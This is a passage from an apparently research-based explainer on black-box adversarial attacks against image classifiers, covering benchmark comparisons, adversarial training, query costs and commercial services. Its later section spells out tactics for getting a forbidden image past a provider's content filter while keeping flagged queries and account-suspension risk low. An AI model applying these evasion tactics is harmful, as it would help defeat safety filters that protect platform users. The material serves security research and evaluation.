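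Zheng and colleagues used substitutes trained for the same task as the targets, so their results show what surrogate-assisted attacks can do under favourable conditions. Their best pair of transfer methods fooled the targets on 78.5% of images on average without sending any queries. Jalwana and colleagues' substitutes, trained on photographs from the web, were far less effective. The two teams used different methods, but the difference in results suggests that the benchmark's ranking could change for an attacker without suitable data.

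Attacks also succeed far more often when they have access to the classifier's scores. In Suya and colleagues' targeted tests, the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of images within 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to every class's score succeeded on nearly all of them.

Comparisons also often leave out computing time. Researchers usually give every transfer attack the same number of steps on the substitute, although some attacks take much longer per step. In tests by Suya and colleagues, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps. But it runs about twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes for each batch of images. Suya and colleagues recommend measuring running time for query attacks too.

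### Some images resist every attack

A benchmark with 1,000 images gives stable averages. Zheng and colleagues drew five sets of ImageNet photographs, each with one image per class, and the attacks kept the same relative order. This stability is expected, because the success rate over 1,000 independently chosen images has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the standard deviation of the average query count is at most 158 queries.

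Individual images vary far more, even within a class. Some needed very few queries with any of the attacks, while on others every attack failed or took thousands of queries. Zheng and colleagues think the difficult photographs lie further from the decision boundary. Their evidence comes from plots of two-dimensional slices through the space of images, coloured by the label the classifier gives at each point. The region with the correct label was larger and less broken up around the difficult photographs. Their explanation is plausible, but a two-dimensional slice can easily miss the nearest part of a boundary in 150,528 dimensions. Measuring the distance with a white-box attack would be a better test.

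How much an attack's results vary between images may matter more to an attacker than the average. Someone who wants any picture of a weapon to pass a filter can give up on a difficult photograph and try another, but someone who needs one particular photograph to pass may find that it is among the hardest to attack. Suya and colleagues criticise published evaluations for reporting overall success rates without showing how they vary between images and tasks.

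### Are transformers harder to fool?

Zheng and colleagues also compared five ImageNet networks, using untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. With most attacks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the recent convolutional network ConvNeXt-T were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3 was about as resistant as the two newer networks to some attacks, including Bandits and Sign-OPT.

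They measured difficulty by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate, which undercounts the queries spent on failures. An attack that averages 500 queries and succeeds on half the images scores 1,000, and so does one that averages 900 and succeeds on 90%. With a budget of 10,000 queries per image, the formula above gives 10,500 queries per success for the first and about 2,000 for the second.

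With full access, the researchers could fool all twelve networks they tested, including six transformers, within the same ℓ∞ limit. The newer networks therefore seem to make adversarial examples harder to find, but the result doesn't show that transformers have fewer of them. Other tests found no such advantage for smaller ℓ2 distances. In Khine and colleagues' targeted attacks, for example, HopSkipJump got closer to the original photographs on a vision transformer than on a ResNet-50.

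Zheng and colleagues resized photographs to between 32 and 400 pixels on each side and found that attacks succeeded less often on the smaller ones. This fits the explanation that many tiny changes add up, because a small image has fewer values to change.

Zheng and colleagues found that the similarity between the perturbations that fool two networks was a better guide to transfer than the networks' types. They tested all 144 pairings of the twelve networks, which belonged to two convolutional families and two transformer families. Examples transferred well within each family, but also between ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and Swin, which is a transformer, so an attacker can't choose a substitute just by matching its type to the target's.

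### Models trained on adversarial examples

Unlike defences that falsify scores, adversarial training tries to move the decision boundary away from the training images. In its usual form, it repeats three steps:

1. For each image in a batch, search within a limit ε for the change that raises the network's loss most, typically with PGD.
2. Adjust the network's parameters so that it labels the altered images correctly.
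3. Take another batch and search again, because the adjusted network has different weaknesses.

If each search takes ten gradient steps, the network needs about eleven gradient calculations per batch instead of one. It also gets more ordinary images wrong. These are the accuracies of the ResNet-50 networks in BlackboxBench on unaltered ImageNet photographs:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% |
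| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit 3 | 62.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 54.5% |
| Fast adversarial training, ℓ∞ limit 1/255 | 43.5% |

Zheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, one of them the fast version in the last row, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries. They ran the same tests on networks defended by random input noise or, for score-based attacks, by the AAA defence. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, while QEBA and two related attacks succeeded on around 40%. RayS and SignFlip kept success rates above 70% against every defence they faced, and MCG's success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended network.

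The high figures need some caution. The fast version was trained against changes of only 1/255, about an eighth of what the attackers could use, so it was a weak test of adversarial training. The RayS result is also hard to reconcile with the GuidedRay paper, in which RayS never succeeded in a targeted attack on ImageNet, even with a much looser limit of 0.2. BlackboxBench allowed 20 times as many queries, but its version of RayS must also have included a way to find a starting direction that reaches the target class, which the original RayS lacks.

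Adversarial training lowered success rates, but the successful attacks took about as many queries as on the ordinary network. When noise was added to the input, attackers needed more queries, but their success rates didn't fall much. One would expect this if adversarial training moves the decision boundary beyond the perturbation limit for some images but not others, while noise leaves the boundary in place and makes it harder to find.

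Adversarial training also makes an ordinary substitute less useful. Zheng and colleagues found that examples transferred poorly between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, even with the same architecture. Networks trained in the same way relied on similar spatial frequencies, and adversarially trained networks relied mainly on frequencies that ordinary ones make little use of. An attacker who suspects this defence should therefore use an adversarially trained substitute, or adapt one to the target's answers as MCG does.

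An attacker may also not notice when results on a substitute stop reflecting results on the target. Suya and colleagues found that transfer attacks fooled the substitutes almost immediately. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, one such attack peaked after about ten steps and then got worse, while its results on the substitute kept improving. In this setting, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points, whereas nearly all of them succeed on ordinary networks when the perturbation limit is large.

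### What the queries cost

At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a million queries cost $2,400. The service may also limit the rate of queries. The table combines that price with a limit of 1,800 requests a minute, which was cited for Google Cloud Vision in 2020.

| Attack on one ImageNet photograph | Queries | Shortest time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, untargeted, average | 73 | 2.4 seconds | $0.18 |
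| NES with all scores, targeted, median | 11,550 | 6.4 minutes | $28 |
| HopSkipJump, full run | 20,000 | 11 minutes | $48 |
| Boundary Attack, run to convergence, average | 1.2 million | 11 hours | $2,880 |
| NES with labels only, targeted, median | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $6,480 |

The prices and limits come from different services and years, so the ratios between the rows are more informative than the amounts. The times also assume that the attacker can send queries without waiting for answers. This is nearly true of HopSkipJump but not of the Boundary Attack, whose 1.2 million queries take about a week at half a second per answer.

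### When a flagged query costs more

Even when every query costs the same, some are riskier than others for an attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter. Each time the filter flags the picture, the provider sees an attempted violation, and it may suspend the account after a few flagged queries. Queries that pass the filter attract less attention. The attacker may therefore prefer an attack that makes more queries in total if fewer of them are flagged.

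Square Attack does badly when attacks are compared by how many of their queries the filter flags. It starts from the original image and stops at the first wrong label, so the filter flags every query except the last. HopSkipJump takes small random steps from the boundary, and about half of them return the original label, so a run of 20,000 queries could produce nearly 10,000 flags.

Attackers can trigger fewer flags by changing how they search for the boundary. In the example from the first section, the line between the original and a misclassified image is 40 units long and crosses the boundary 13.7 units from the original. Repeatedly halving the search interval locates the crossing to within 1 unit in six queries, and the filter flags three of them. Walking inwards from the misclassified end in steps of 1 unit takes 27 queries, but the filter flags only the last. The walk is the better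 choice if a flagged query is more than 11.5 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

Attackers can also estimate the boundary's slope from slightly inside the misclassified region. By the earlier calculation for HopSkipJump, this can reduce the share of steps that cross back from 50% to 16%. Attackers need about 1.5 times as many queries for an equally accurate estimate, but still trigger half as many flags. Stateful detection weakens both tactics because it looks for similar images regardless of the labels they receive.

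### From test images to real services

Tests on commercial recognition services have used far fewer images than the benchmarks. Most of these commercial tests described in earlier sections show between one and ten examples, which is enough to prove that an attack can work on a hidden model but not to measure how often it does.

The SimBA test on Google Cloud Vision is more informative because it covered 50 images. It measured a success rate of about 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. A provider can also replace its model or change its answers at any time, so each result applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test.

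Attackers outside research have other ways to get past a classifier. An analysis of real-world attacks by Apruzzese and colleagues, cited by Suya and colleagues, found that attackers prefer effective methods that take little effort and are easy to automate. They care about total effort, including the time spent collecting data, training substitutes and opening accounts, and a query count measures only part of that. Suya and colleagues add that the image classifiers in these studies are not critical to anyone's security, and they see little evidence that rankings based on photographs would help someone choose an attack on, for example, a malware detector.
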